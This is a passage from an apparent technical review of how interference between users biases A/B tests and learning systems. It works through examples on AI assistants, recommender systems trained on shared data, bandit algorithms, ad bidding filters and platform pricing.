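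The bias also depends on how people are assigned to arms. Some experiments put people in pairs and treat one member of each pair, and Sävje and colleagues warn that this causes bias if the two affect each other. Suppose the email company pairs colleagues who write only to each other. Each treated person's contact is then untreated, and vice versa, so the treatment arm averages α + β and the control arm averages α + γ. The naive estimate, β − γ, is −1 for the short-email assistant, whose true effect is 5, and 5 for the padded-email assistant, whose true effect is −1.

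### Field experiments with AI assistance

Some researchers running field experiments on AI assistance argue that spillovers are small without measuring them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers seven uses of generative AI at an online retailer, including a customer-service chatbot tested on 44,000 consumers in September and October 2023. Its case for limited spillovers is that the treated users were a small fraction of all users, most of the experiments were short, and the AI mostly worked in the background. A small treated group does keep the control arm nearly free of spillovers, but it doesn't help predict the effect of a launch, because the naive estimate leaves out γ however small the group is.

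In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) examined whether workers were affected by their coworkers' access to an AI assistant. Their experiment ran at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half of the 7,137 workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into software for email, documents and meetings. Access cut the time these workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 11.7, and did not significantly change their time in meetings.

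Dillon and colleagues split the workers by the share of their close colleagues who had Copilot. Access reduced email time by 1.43 hours a week for workers above the median share and by 1.16 hours for those below it. It reduced the time from creation to completion of co-authored documents by 54 hours above the median and 18 hours below it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even above the median, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, and the experiment did not randomize that share.

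This comparison tests whether Copilot is more useful to a worker whose colleagues also have it, as with the note-sharing tool. It doesn't measure γ. If colleagues' use of Copilot saved or added an hour of work a week for everyone around them, it would affect treated and control workers equally, and subtracting control from treated outcomes within each group would remove the effect. The null result could therefore occur even if colleagues' use had a large effect on workers without access.

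*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that directly measured a medical chatbot's effects on people without access to it. The trial ran at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, from June 2 to July 3, 2025. Patients with access could describe their symptoms to the chatbot before an appointment. A spillover could arise if doctors who saw many of these patients changed how they treated everyone.

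Chen and colleagues randomly divided 179 doctors into an exposed group of 117 and an unexposed group of 62. They offered the chatbot to a random half of the exposed doctors' patients and to none of the unexposed doctors' patients. The data cover 11,666 visits to exposed doctors and 6,010 to unexposed ones.

The chatbot usually added warnings when it discussed medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests freely. Among patients of exposed doctors, access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 87%. Access also raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from an average of 23%.

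Chen and colleagues looked for spillovers by comparing exposed doctors' patients who had no access with unexposed doctors' patients. They found no statistically significant differences in prescriptions, tests or return visits. For example, 21% to 22% of visits in both groups included a test, compared with 24.7% among patients with access. The two groups of doctors also showed no differences in practice after the trial ended.

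The doctors had little exposure, though. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access, so about 9% of the exposed doctors' visits in the trial involved a patient who had used it. If the spillover grew in proportion to the share of patients with access, and equaled the direct effect when all patients had access, prescriptions to patients without access would have fallen by only about 2.3 points. A smaller spillover would have been even harder to detect, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the exposure rate in their trial. The comparison also measures only influence that passes through doctors. If a patient shared the chatbot's advice with a relative who saw an unexposed doctor, the relative's visit would still count as unexposed.

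## Training both arms on shared data

Two users can affect each other if the algorithms that serve them learn from the same data, even if the users never meet or compete for anything. Recommendation systems are the best-studied case. A video app predicts how each user will respond to each video, shows the videos with the best predictions, records the responses, and retrains the model on them. During an A/B test, companies usually train on records from both arms, so what treated users watch can change what the app later shows control users.

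*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of an app that ranks videos by a weighted sum of predictions of whether the user will finish a video and how long they will watch it. People often finish short videos but spend more time on long ones. If the treatment puts more weight on watching time, treated users see more long videos. The shared log then contains more long videos than the old ranking alone would produce, but fewer than the new ranking alone would. Both arms get their predictions from a model trained on this mixture, which would not exist after a launch.

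In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025) call the error caused by training both arms on shared data "symbiosis bias". Sharing data violates both parts of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). A user's outcome depends on other users' assignments, and each arm contains a hidden version of its algorithm that has learned partly from the other arm.

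The error can only arise if the models retrain during the test. If a company retrains its model monthly, a two-week test could end before either arm's model trained on data from the other arm. A model that changes several times a day, as Cursor's Composer can, could train on the other arm's data within hours if both arms shared a log.

### A worked example

A recommender can show videos that it already predicts a user will like, or it can explore by showing unfamiliar ones to find out who likes them. Exploration tends to annoy users now and improve the predictions later.

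Suppose the treatment explores more than the current algorithm, and this lowers each treated user's satisfaction by 1 unit. If everyone had the treatment, the extra data would improve the predictions enough to raise each user's satisfaction by 1.5 units, so the true effect of a launch is +0.5 units per user.

In a test on half of the users, the shared log contains half as much exploration data as it would under full deployment. If the benefit grows in proportion to the data, this adds 0.75 units for every user. Treated users end up at −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 and control users at +0.75, so the naive estimate is −1. A company that used this number as a reward would train its system to stop exploring, although exploration helps. The arithmetic is the same as for the email assistant, with β = −1 and γ = 1.5, but the spillover passes through a training log instead of an inbox.

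Brennan and colleagues use a more general model, in which the value of data depends on which algorithm produced it and which one is learning from it. In a simplified version, βₐ is the direct effect of algorithm a on its users, and γₐᵦ is what algorithm a would gain if all of its data came from algorithm b. With the treatment as algorithm 1, the control as algorithm 0, and half of the users in each arm,

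true effect = (β₁ − β₀) + (γ₁₁ − γ₀₀)

naive estimate = (β₁ − β₀) + ½(γ₁₁ + γ₁₀ − γ₀₁ − γ₀₀)

In the example, exploration data is worth 1.5 to either algorithm, so γ₁₁ = γ₀₁ = 1.5, and the other two values are zero. The two algorithms benefit equally, so the data terms in the naive estimate cancel. If the control algorithm could not use exploration data, γ₀₁ would be zero and the estimate would be −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. The size of the bias therefore depends on both algorithms, and the same new algorithm can look better against one competitor than another.

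### Which feedback a test should measure

If the company launches the exploring algorithm, that algorithm will keep learning from the data it generates, and the 1.5 units will be part of what the company gets. Brennan and colleagues therefore argue that an A/B test should measure the feedback loop within each algorithm. The test should block the loop between the two algorithms, because that loop will disappear once everyone has the same algorithm.

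Freezing both models during the test prevents both kinds of loop. In the example, neither arm would gain anything from new data, and the estimate would again be −1. But each algorithm would need to learn from the data it would have after a launch, and a test on only some of the users cannot fully provide that data.

### Simulations and live systems

Brennan and colleagues simulated a community of 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods. Ten new items appeared in each period, so the algorithms always had little data on some items. Users could take an item or pass, and the outcome was how often they took one. After ten periods of random recommendations, the simulated platform tested four algorithms against each other in pairs. One used every user's true preferences, one recommended at random, one recommended items similar to those a user had already taken, and one recommended items that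 similar users had taken.

Most of the ordinary tests were biased, and in the worst cases they overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often users would take an algorithm's recommendations. In many pairings, the bias in an algorithm's result shrank as its share of users grew. This would be expected if the algorithm had been relying on the other arm's exploration, since that arm then had fewer users to explore with.

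Evidence from live tests is less clear. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (Guo, Naeff and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's test of a short-video recommender that explored by giving a larger bonus to topics it had seldom shown a user, a method called upper confidence bound (UCB). The bonus for a topic is √(ln N/Nₐ), where N is the number of videos shown to the user so far and Nₐ is the number on that topic. If a user has clicked on 99 of 100 football videos and one of three romantic ones, then with the bonus at full weight, football scores 0.99 + 0.22 = 1.21 and romance scores 0.33 + 1.24 = 1.57, so the app shows another romantic video.

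For three weeks, both arms used a model trained on everyone's data. Users in the exploring arm played more videos than those in the control arm at first, but the gap then narrowed. For the next two weeks, Meta trained a separate model on each arm's data, and the gap widened again. Overall, the exploring arm had about 0.5% more plays. Guo and colleagues had predicted this pattern because the control arm would catch up by learning from the exploring arm's data. But the two phases ran one after the other, and no group kept the shared model throughout, so some of the change could have come from the novelty wearing off or from other events in those weeks.

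Brennan and colleagues looked for the same leak in a later test that assigned whole countries to the two arms of an experiment on a large recommender system. The treatment promoted recently published content. Viewing of recent content rose more in control countries where people tended to watch the same things as people in treated countries. Among treated countries, this overlap made almost no difference. Few people have much contact with users in other countries, so shared training data is a plausible explanation. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is weak in that it compares each country before and during the test. Nobody randomized how similar the countries' tastes were, and countries with similar tastes could have changed together for other reasons.

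More recently, Zheng and Zhao (2025) argue in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that experiments tend to make new algorithms look worse than they are, because a new algorithm usually starts with a small share of users and trains mostly on data that the old one produced. Their evidence comes from the gaming platform Roblox, which redesigned the thumbnails in a recommendation feed in two phases. Tests before each phase found no significant effect, but analyses after each launch found an improvement. Changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than in their tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and training data is only one possible cause. For example, after the first launch, creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, which they had little reason to do for a small test.

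### When the worse algorithm wins

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* asks when symbiosis bias makes a company pick the wrong algorithm. Its setting is the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. An algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, and each choice brings a random reward whose average the algorithm doesn't know. (Bandit papers call the options "arms", but here an arm is always a version in an experiment.)

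The usual measure of failure is regret, which is the total reward the best option would bring on average, minus the total the algorithm actually collects. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and Yₜ is the reward from the algorithm's choice for user t, the regret over T users is

R = Tμ* − Σ Yₜ

Suppose a website recommends one of two cleaning companies to each new user. One company satisfies 80% of its customers and the other satisfies 20%. The site's expected regret goes up by 0.6 each time it recommends the worse company.

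A greedy algorithm tries each company once, then always recommends the one with the higher average so far. If the good company disappoints its first customer and the bad one pleases its first, their averages are 0 and 1. The bad company's average can fall after that, but it can never reach 0, so the algorithm recommends the bad company forever. This happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. This case alone adds about 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 per user to the expected regret, or 24 for a thousand users and 24,000 for a million. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of users is called linear, and no algorithm's regret can grow faster.

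Algorithms that keep exploring, but less and less often, do far better. Two examples are UCB and ε-greedy. The latter recommends a random company with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise behaves like the greedy algorithm. With the right settings, the regret of both grows only logarithmically with T.

The ranking changes when a greedy algorithm and an explorer share their data in an A/B test. The explorer's recommendations soon reveal that the good company is good, and the greedy algorithm then recommends it too. The paper proves that the greedy algorithm's expected regret stays below a constant, however long the test runs. The explorer's regret still grows at least logarithmically because it keeps exploring. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the test, but if it is launched, it will have no explorer to learn from, and its regret will be linear again.

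A partner that explores very little can still cause this. The theorem covers any partner that is nearly certain to choose the best option at least (4/Δ²) ln T times, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other. In the cleaning example, Δ is 0.6, so the partner needs to recommend the good company only about 154 times in a test where it serves a million users.

The test gives the right answer when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. Suppose one version of the cleaning site keeps recommending a random company to 10% of its users. Half of those recommendations are bad, so it loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03 per user, and data from the other arm doesn't reduce that loss. The paper proves that sharing data preserves the sign of the comparison for pairs of ε-greedy or UCB algorithms that explore at different rates, provided each explores at least as much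 as it should.

An algorithm's starting beliefs can matter as well as its exploration. The paper simulates versions of Thompson sampling, which starts with a guess about each option and updates it with experience. When the versions shared data, those with worse initial guesses still performed worse on average, but a single test was more likely to pick the wrong winner, probably because the shared data corrected the bad guesses and narrowed the gap.

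These results assume that all users have the same preferences, which makes data from one user as useful as possible for another. At the opposite extreme, an app that trained a separate model for each user would have almost no symbiosis bias. The paper also conjectures that no experimental procedure gets the sign right for every pair of algorithms.

### A warning sign during ramp-up

Companies often ramp up a test, starting with a small share of users and increasing it in steps. The same paper proposes using these steps to detect a misleading result. If one algorithm looks better in the test, giving it to more users should raise the average outcome across both arms. If the average falls instead, the company should suspect that the apparent winner depends on the other algorithm's data.

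The check works well in the exploring recommender example. If a share p of users has the treatment, its direct effect lowers the average outcome by p and the better data raises it by 1.5p, for a net gain of 0.5p. The treatment arm looks 1 unit worse than the control arm at every step, but the overall average rises each time the treatment reaches more people. Comparing any two steps would reveal the contradiction, given enough data to measure the averages precisely.

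Ramping up gradually works less well with a greedy algorithm, because a few users on an exploring algorithm can generate enough data for many users on the greedy one. In the paper's simulation, a greedy algorithm gradually replaces UCB. The greedy algorithm looks better throughout, and total regret starts to climb steeply only when about 96% of users have it. A company that stopped ramping up at 90% would not see this increase. Comparing averages from different steps also means comparing different dates, so a seasonal dip could trigger a false alarm or hide a real problem.

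### Separate logs and separate catalogues

The most direct remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own arm, as Meta did in its second phase. Brennan and colleagues call this a data-diverted experiment. It blocks the feedback loop between the algorithms but also weakens the loop within each one, because each has less data than it would after a launch.

With half of the users in each arm, the exploring recommender would get 0.75 of its 1.5 units and the control arm would get none. The estimate would be −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, which is closer to the truth of +0.5 but still has the wrong sign. With two arms of 10% each, it would be −0.85. These figures hold only if the benefit is proportional to the amount of data. If half of the exploration data gave 90% of the benefit, the even split would yield −1 + 1.35 = +0.35, and the company would make the right choice. Separate logs are therefore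 most useful to very large platforms, where even one arm has plenty of data.

Arms of unequal size create a further bias, since the algorithm with more users also gets more training data. Brennan and colleagues mention avoiding this by comparing two equal groups and leaving everyone else on the current algorithm, outside the analysis. Another obstacle is that a company running many tests at once would have to train and store separate models for each, which Zheng and Zhao say can be prohibitively expensive.

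Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, used separate logs on one of Google's short-video platforms to measure the value of exploration data. They trained one model on data from an exploring system and another on data from the ordinary system, each with 5% of traffic. They then showed each model's recommendations to a separate group of users, without further exploration. Users of the model trained on exploration data were more satisfied, and the difference kept growing over three months. Because neither group was subject to exploration during this comparison, it measures only the value of the data, and a launch decision would also have to account for losses from exploring.

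Exploration can also benefit a platform by helping new videos find an audience. Separate logs don't capture this benefit, because both arms still draw on the same videos, and a video that becomes popular in one arm is popular in the other. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, in what they call a user-corpus co-diverted experiment. Each arm had 5% of users and 5% of videos, and its users saw only its videos. The proportions have to match, because 5% of users exploring the entire catalogue would barely change it. Videos from the same creator usually went to the same arm.

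Su and colleagues counted only the responses a video received after it stopped qualifying for special promotion, so that views from the promotion itself would not count as a benefit of exploration. Within seven days of that point, 119% more videos in the exploring arm had over 100 positive responses, and 59% more had over 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that arm passed thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million. The gap grew over time, partly because creators in the exploring arm produced more videos that found an audience.

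Dividing the catalogue can make the service worse for users. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew during the test. If a smaller catalogue reduces both algorithms' performance equally, the comparison between them is unaffected. But an algorithm that is especially good at finding niche videos has fewer to find, so the test understates its advantage. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an even split of the catalogue hides half of that advantage.

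In their simulation, both designs reduced the average error for every pair of algorithms, as did assigning clusters of similar users to the same arm. Dividing both users and items worked best at the main settings and clustering worked least well, but the order depended on the algorithms and on how distinct the users' tastes were. Clustering gave less precise estimates, but unlike the other two designs, it did not deprive the algorithms of data or items, which introduces a new error in the opposite direction.

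### Weighted training

Keeping a separate log for each arm excludes data that would do no harm. If both algorithms would have shown a user the same video, it doesn't matter which of them did. Si proposes keeping the shared log and training a separate model for each arm on all of it, weighted to resemble the data that arm's algorithm would have produced alone.

To compute the weights, an additional model estimates the probability g that each record came from the treatment arm. If p is the share of users in treatment, a record's weight is g/p when training the treatment model and (1 − g)/(1 − p) when training the control model.

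Suppose half of the users are in each arm, and 60% of the videos that the treatment shows are long, compared with 40% for the control. Half of the videos in the shared log are then long. A long video has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment arm, so its weight in the treatment model is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A short one has a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Long videos then make up 0.5 × 1.2 = 60% of the weighted log, the same share as in the treatment arm. If the two algorithms behaved identically, every weight would be 1 and both models could use all of the data. If only the treatment showed a certain video, its weight in the control model would be 0, so the control arm could not benefit from exploration that only the treatment had done.

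Si proves that, when the estimated probabilities are accurate, no other weighting that reproduces the right mixture has a smaller average squared weight, a measure of how much noise the weights add. Si then simulated 100 tests of the video app, each with 1.28 million users. The table shows the results for the share of recommended videos that were short, in percentage points. The last column shows the false positive rate in A/A tests, which should be 5%. Both arms of an A/A test have the same algorithm, so any significant difference is a false positive.

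| Training method | Bias, 50% treated | Standard deviation, 50% treated | Bias, 20% treated | False positives in A/A tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4% |
| Frozen models | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 6% |
| Separate logs | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 94% |
| Weighted training | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 45% |

Weighted training had the smallest bias in both cases. With only 20% of users in treatment, separate logs were as inaccurate as the shared log, but in the opposite direction. False positives are a serious problem for both remedies because two models trained on different data, or on the same data with different weights, will differ somewhat by chance. This difference affects all the users in an arm at once, and the standard formula does not account for it because it treats users as independent. Weighted training did better on the other two outcomes, with false-positive rates of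 9% and 11%, while separate logs still had rates of 60% or more.

The method also needs two full models and a third for the weights. Brennan and colleagues doubt that companies can easily estimate the probabilities in practice. Si found that a small neural network was good enough in the simulation, even though it predicted the arm only slightly better than chance. However, the simulated app had just two types of video.

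### Filtering out disagreements

Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, apply a simpler idea to online advertising. Their company, Dable, bids for advertising space on behalf of advertisers. For each available space, its model chooses an ad and a price, and a record enters the training log only if the bid wins. Weights like Si's would be hard to calculate here because they would have to account for the chance that each model's bid would win. The Bid-Aware Filter Family instead keeps or drops whole records. It drops a record from the other arm if the two models disagree too much about it.

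To decide whether model B should train on a record from model A, the filter replays the request through B and measures disagreement in two ways. The first is the fraction of ads that B ranks above A's choice. If B ranks three of 30 ads above it, the disagreement is 3/30 = 0.1. The second is how much less B would have bid, as a fraction of A's bid, since B might have lost the auction with a lower bid. If A bid $2 and B would have bid $1.50, the disagreement is 0.50/2 = 0.25. The company sets a limit for each measure, and the filter keeps only records below both limits. If both limits are 1, the models share everything, and if either is 0, they share nothing.

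In a simulation, Oh and colleagues compared each filtered model with a reference version of B that had served all users and trained only on its own data. They used a standard distance between probability distributions to measure how far each model's choice of ads was from the reference's. In thousandths, the distance was 6.61 with a fully shared log, 0.80 with separate logs, and 0.51 when the filter kept only the records where both models would have chosen the same ad, which were about 22% of A's log. A filter on bids alone did no better than sharing everything, because the simulated models often disagreed about ads and rarely about bids.

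The live test covered one advertiser on one ad exchange and had three stages:

1. For two days, the reference model handled all of the traffic and trained only on its own data.
2. For two days, the reference and the older model each handled half of the traffic, with no retraining, to produce a mixed log like that of an ordinary A/B test.
3. For three days, five models each handled a fifth of the traffic. One was the reference, and the other four had trained on different selections from the mixed log.

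By this standard, the best method is the one whose model performs most like the reference, whether or not it earns more. The table gives the results of the third stage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Costs are in local currency.

| Training data | Cost per click | Share of ads clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 19.58 (13.33 to 32.16) | 1.19% (0.71 to 1.78) |
| All records | 9.73 (5.95 to 20.08) | 3.13% (1.48 to 5.25) |
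| Own records only | 10.74 (7.08 to 16.59) | 2.58% (1.71 to 3.57) |
| Strict filter on bids | 20.02 (12.16 to 34.61) | 1.97% (1.20 to 2.98) |
| Limits of 0.5 on ads and bids | 24.94 (10.78 to 131.49) | 0.79% (0.12 to 1.77) |

Both filtered models were closer to the reference than the unfiltered ones on both measures. But every interval overlapped the reference's, so the order could be due to chance. The reference had also trained on data from earlier days than the other four, so some of the differences could reflect changes in the market.

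The simulation and the live test also favoured different filters. The strict bid filter had the closest cost per click in the live test, but did as poorly as full sharing in the simulation. The live test did not include the strict ad filter, which had done best in the simulation. Oh and colleagues conclude that each company should search for the limits that suit its own system. Searching with their protocol means giving a new model all the traffic in the tested market for days before the company knows how good the model is. For this reason, Oh and colleagues confined the trial to one advertiser.

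## When a biased reward reverses the direction of training

Interference can make training push a system away from the outcome its developers want. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The reward comes from a mixed deployment, in which different people get different versions or outputs at the same time.
2. What one person gets affects other people's outcomes.
3. Training changes the policy in whatever direction raises the reward.
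4. The errors in the reward don't cancel out over many updates.

If all four conditions hold, training increases the benefit of having the treatment when others lack it, which may differ from the benefit of everyone having it.

### Testing the premises

An A/B test is a mixed deployment by design, but a deployment can also be mixed when every user is on the same checkpoint, because the model's outputs vary randomly. Suppose the email assistant that pads its messages drafts emails each week for a random share π of the staff, and everyone else writes their own. To determine whether to raise π, a policy gradient method multiplies each person's outcome by 1/π if they had drafts and by −1/(1 − π) if they didn't, then averages the results. The expected value of this average is the mean outcome with drafts minus the mean outcome without them, which is what the naive estimate measures.

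Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, prove that when an experiment assigns each person by an independent coin flip, slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment changes the average outcome at a rate equal to the direct effect plus the indirect effect. The direct effect is the average effect of a person's treatment on that person, and the indirect effect is its average effect on everyone else combined. The naive estimate captures only the direct effect.

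For the padded emails, the two effects are 2 and −3 hours a week, whatever the value of π, so the policy gradient estimates a slope of +2 when the true slope is −1. Training would raise π until everyone had the assistant, and the staff would lose an average of 0.1 hours a week with each increase of 10 percentage points.

How much people affect each other depends on the product. Colleagues read each other's emails, but two programmers who accept code suggestions in unrelated projects probably don't influence each other much. If the indirect effect is zero, the two slopes are the same and interference does no harm.

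A training algorithm optimizes its reward even if that reward is biased, though people can intervene. Offline evaluations like Cursor's can keep a bad checkpoint from being deployed, but they usually test a model by itself, so they are unlikely to detect harm that arises from how users affect one another. Company-wide totals could reveal that harm if nothing else changed them at the same time.

Sampling noise tends to cancel out, because updates are as likely to go too far in one direction as in the other, but bias does not. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) analyses stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by small steps along noisy estimates of a slope. The paper divides the bias into a part that shrinks in proportion to the true slope and a part that can remain when the true slope is zero. If there is only the proportional part,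 and it is smaller than the slope, training can still converge to a solution. Otherwise, training may only get within a certain distance of a solution, however many steps it takes.

### Errors of size and errors of sign

In the cabin example, the naive estimate was twice the true effect, but both were positive, so a company that cared only about bookings would still choose the right version. The Airbnb fee experiment that Holtz describes had a similar error. In the ordinary test, higher fees reduced bookings by an estimated 0.207 per listing. In a version with less interference, the estimated reduction was 0.139. (Airbnb multiplied both figures by a constant to keep the real numbers private.)

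A second Airbnb experiment tested a pricing algorithm that suggested higher prices to hosts. Holtz estimates that interference accounted for 54% of the measured loss of bookings, plus or minus 65 percentage points. A share above 100% would mean the true effect had the opposite sign, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule that out.

To decide whether to raise fees, Airbnb needs to know how many bookings it would lose, not just that it would lose some. When a reward weighs a quantity against something else, such as a price, a cost or a second metric, an error in the size of that quantity can give the reward the wrong sign, as with the discount in the cabin example.

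*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* proves that the sign can also reverse when algorithms share training data, so that the worse algorithm wins. In advertising auctions, bidders' expectations can cause the reversal. Advertisers often bid before the platform decides which auction format to use, so their bids respond to the mixture of formats. *A/B Testing of Auctions* (Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov, 2016) considers a test of selling one unit against selling two, where the highest bidders win and pay what they bid.

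For any set of bids, selling two units brings in more money because a second bidder also pays, so the test always favours selling two. But if the platform always sold two units, advertisers could win with lower bids. With only two bidders, both would win whatever they bid, so neither would have a reason to bid more than zero, and the platform would earn nothing.

A more precise test can do more harm when the estimated effect has the wrong sign. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) simulates tests that switch a whole system between arms, with effects that carry over from one period to later ones. Mild carryover shrank the estimated effect, and severe carryover reversed its sign. When the sign was reversed, methods for reducing noise raised the risk of a statistically significant result in the wrong direction.

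### Following the wrong price gradient

A company can change prices in small steps, much as training changes a policy, so prices make it possible to work out exactly where a biased reward leads. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) studies tests in which the treatment price differs only slightly from the control price. For such small changes, the global treatment effect per dollar of price change is the slope of total profit as everyone's price rises, so the test is meant to measure a gradient.

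Suppose a platform sells two equal groups of similar products and has no costs. Some buyers who find one group too expensive switch to the other, so the number of sales in each group is

demand = 100 − 2 × own price + 1 × other group's price

If both groups have the same price p, each sells 100 − p units and earns p(100 − p). This is highest at a price of 50, where each group earns 2,500.

The platform currently charges 40 and tests a price of 41 on one group.

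1. The treated group sells 100 − 82 + 40 = 58 units and earns 58 × 41 = 2,378.
2. The control group sells 100 − 80 + 41 = 61 units and earns 61 × 40 = 2,440.
3. The naive estimate is 2,378 − 2,440 = −62, so the increase appears to lose money.
4. If both groups charged 41, each would sell 59 units and earn 2,419. At a price of 40, each earns 2,400. The true effect is +19.

When a buyer switches from the treatment group to the control group, the test counts that buyer twice, as a loss to treatment and as a gain to control. If all prices rose together, buyers would have no cheaper group to switch to.

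For very small price changes, the two slopes are

true slope = (100 − p) − p = 100 − 2p

naive slope = (100 − p) − 3p = 100 − 4p

In both expressions, 100 − p is the gain from charging existing buyers a dollar more. The other term is the price times the apparent loss of sales. When everyone's price rises by a dollar, each group loses one sale. In the test, the treated group loses two sales and the control group gains one, so the difference between them is three sales.

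The slopes differ by 2p. Johari, Page and Weintraub prove a general formula for this gap, which is the effect of the control price on the treatment group's profit plus the effect of the treatment price on the control group's profit. Here each effect is p × 1. The naive estimate omits the effect on the treatment group and subtracts the effect on the control group, although a launch would include both kinds of effect. The proof assumes that two groups with the same price behave like scaled-down copies of the whole market.

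| Price | Revenue per group | True slope | Naive slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 60 | 20 |
| 25 | 1,875 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 20 | −60 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0 | −100 |
| 60 | 2,400 | −20 | −140 |

Both slopes are positive at prices below 25 and negative at prices above 50. Between 25 and 50, the naive slope is negative when it should be positive. A learner that follows the naive slope stops at 25 and earns 1,875, which is 25% less than the maximum.

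If the learner starts at 40 and changes the price by a tenth of the naive slope each time, the price falls to 34, then 30.4, then 28.2. Revenue per group falls from 2,400 to 2,244, 2,116 and 2,027, even though by the naive slope each cut should raise it.

Training on a biased reward can still improve on a poor starting point. A learner that starts at a price of 80 earns only 1,600 per group there and earns more at 25. But on the way down it passes the best price and keeps cutting.

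The loss depends heavily on how readily buyers switch. Suppose each extra dollar on the other group's price adds g sales instead of one, and each extra dollar on a group's own price removes 1 + g. The market as a whole responds to price as before, but the learner stops at 50/(1 + g) and loses a fraction (g/(1 + g))² of the maximum revenue. With g = 1, this is the 25% loss above. With g = 0.1, the learner stops at about 45 and loses less than 1%, because revenue is nearly flat close to its peak.

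### Evidence from rental markets

Johari, Page and Weintraub also analyse a model of a rental market in which customers book identical listings for a limited time. Whatever the balance of supply and demand, there is a range of prices at which the naive estimate for profit has the wrong sign. This is true whether the platform randomizes customers or listings, and whatever share of them it treats. The range always ends at the most profitable price, where the true slope of profit with respect to price is zero, so even a small bias can determine the sign of the estimate.

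In one numerical example, repeated naive tests led to a profit more than 4% below the maximum when supply and demand were roughly balanced. In very unbalanced markets, the shortfall could reach 20% to 40%.

To see whether reversals could happen on Airbnb, they used estimates that Farronato and Fradkin had published in 2022, covering four market segments in each of ten American cities. For economy listings in Boston, the estimated cost was $81.40 and the price elasticity of demand was −2.33, meaning that a 1% rise in price would reduce bookings by 2.33%. The data did not include the cross-price elasticity, which is the percentage change in demand for control listings when the price of treated listings rises by 1%. With price p, cost c, elasticity e and cross-price elasticity x, a test on half of the listings gives the wrong sign when

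2x ≥ p/(p − c) + e ≥ 0

The right-hand inequality holds when the price is at or below the most profitable level, and the left-hand one holds when the bias is at least as large as the true effect. If the elasticity stays at −2.33, the most profitable price is about $143. A cross-price elasticity of 2 would then give the wrong sign at any price from about $97 to $143, and a cross-price elasticity of 0.25 would shrink that range to about $126 to $143.

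Johari, Page and Weintraub found similar results for the other segments and cities. These calculations make reversals plausible on Airbnb, but they don't show that one has happened, because neither the market prices nor the cross-price elasticities are known.

They also propose a correction for tests that split the products equally. By symmetry, the two cross-effects are the same size, so a platform needs to measure only one of them, by comparing the control group's sales during the test with its sales beforehand. In the example, sales in the control group rose from 60 to 61 when the other group's price went up by a dollar. The estimated bias is 2 × 40 × 1 = 80, and adding it to the naive estimate of −62 gives +18, close to the true effect of +19.

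The correction works only with an equal split, and it estimates the bias from the control group alone, which uses the data inefficiently. It also requires the market to stay steady. If a holiday added two sales to each group during the test, the control group would appear to have gained three sales from the price change. The corrected estimate would be about +180, when the true effect was +21.

### The case for leaving the bias alone

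A company may not need to correct the bias if it only wants to decide whether to launch a change. In *When Does Interference Matter?*, Johari, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that for many changes a platform is no worse off with the naive test, and may be better off.

The paper models a platform with a fixed number of identical listings, where customers are less likely to book when fewer listings are free. The platform randomizes customers, divides the naive estimate by its usual standard error, and treats the result as significant if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The argument applies to treatments the paper calls sign-consistent. A treatment is sign-consistent if it never lowers the average customer's chance of booking, however many listings are free, or if it never raises that chance. A simpler checkout page might qualify, since it would probably help or hinder customers in much the same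 way in a busy week as in a quiet one.

For these treatments, the naive test gives false positives at the intended rate of about 5% in large samples. If a sign-consistent treatment has no global effect, it cannot change booking probabilities, because a change in one direction would have altered total bookings. The experiment is then an A/A test, in which customers still compete for listings but their labels don't affect who gets one. The expected difference between the arms is zero, and the usual formula for its variance is correct on average because the correlations within and between arms cancel.

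The naive test is also better at detecting real effects, because its expected estimate has the right sign and is larger than the true effect. An unbiased estimate from the same data is likely to be very noisy. It requires knowing how customers behave at the levels of availability typical when everyone has the treatment, and at those typical when nobody does. In a large market, a mixed test rarely reaches either. The paper proves that the smallest possible variance of an unbiased estimator grows exponentially with the number of listings.

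One of its numerical examples has 200 listings and a treatment that raises the share of customers who book from 33.2% to 35.4%. With between 1,000 and 100,000 customers, the naive test missed this effect less often than a test based on the most precise unbiased estimator.

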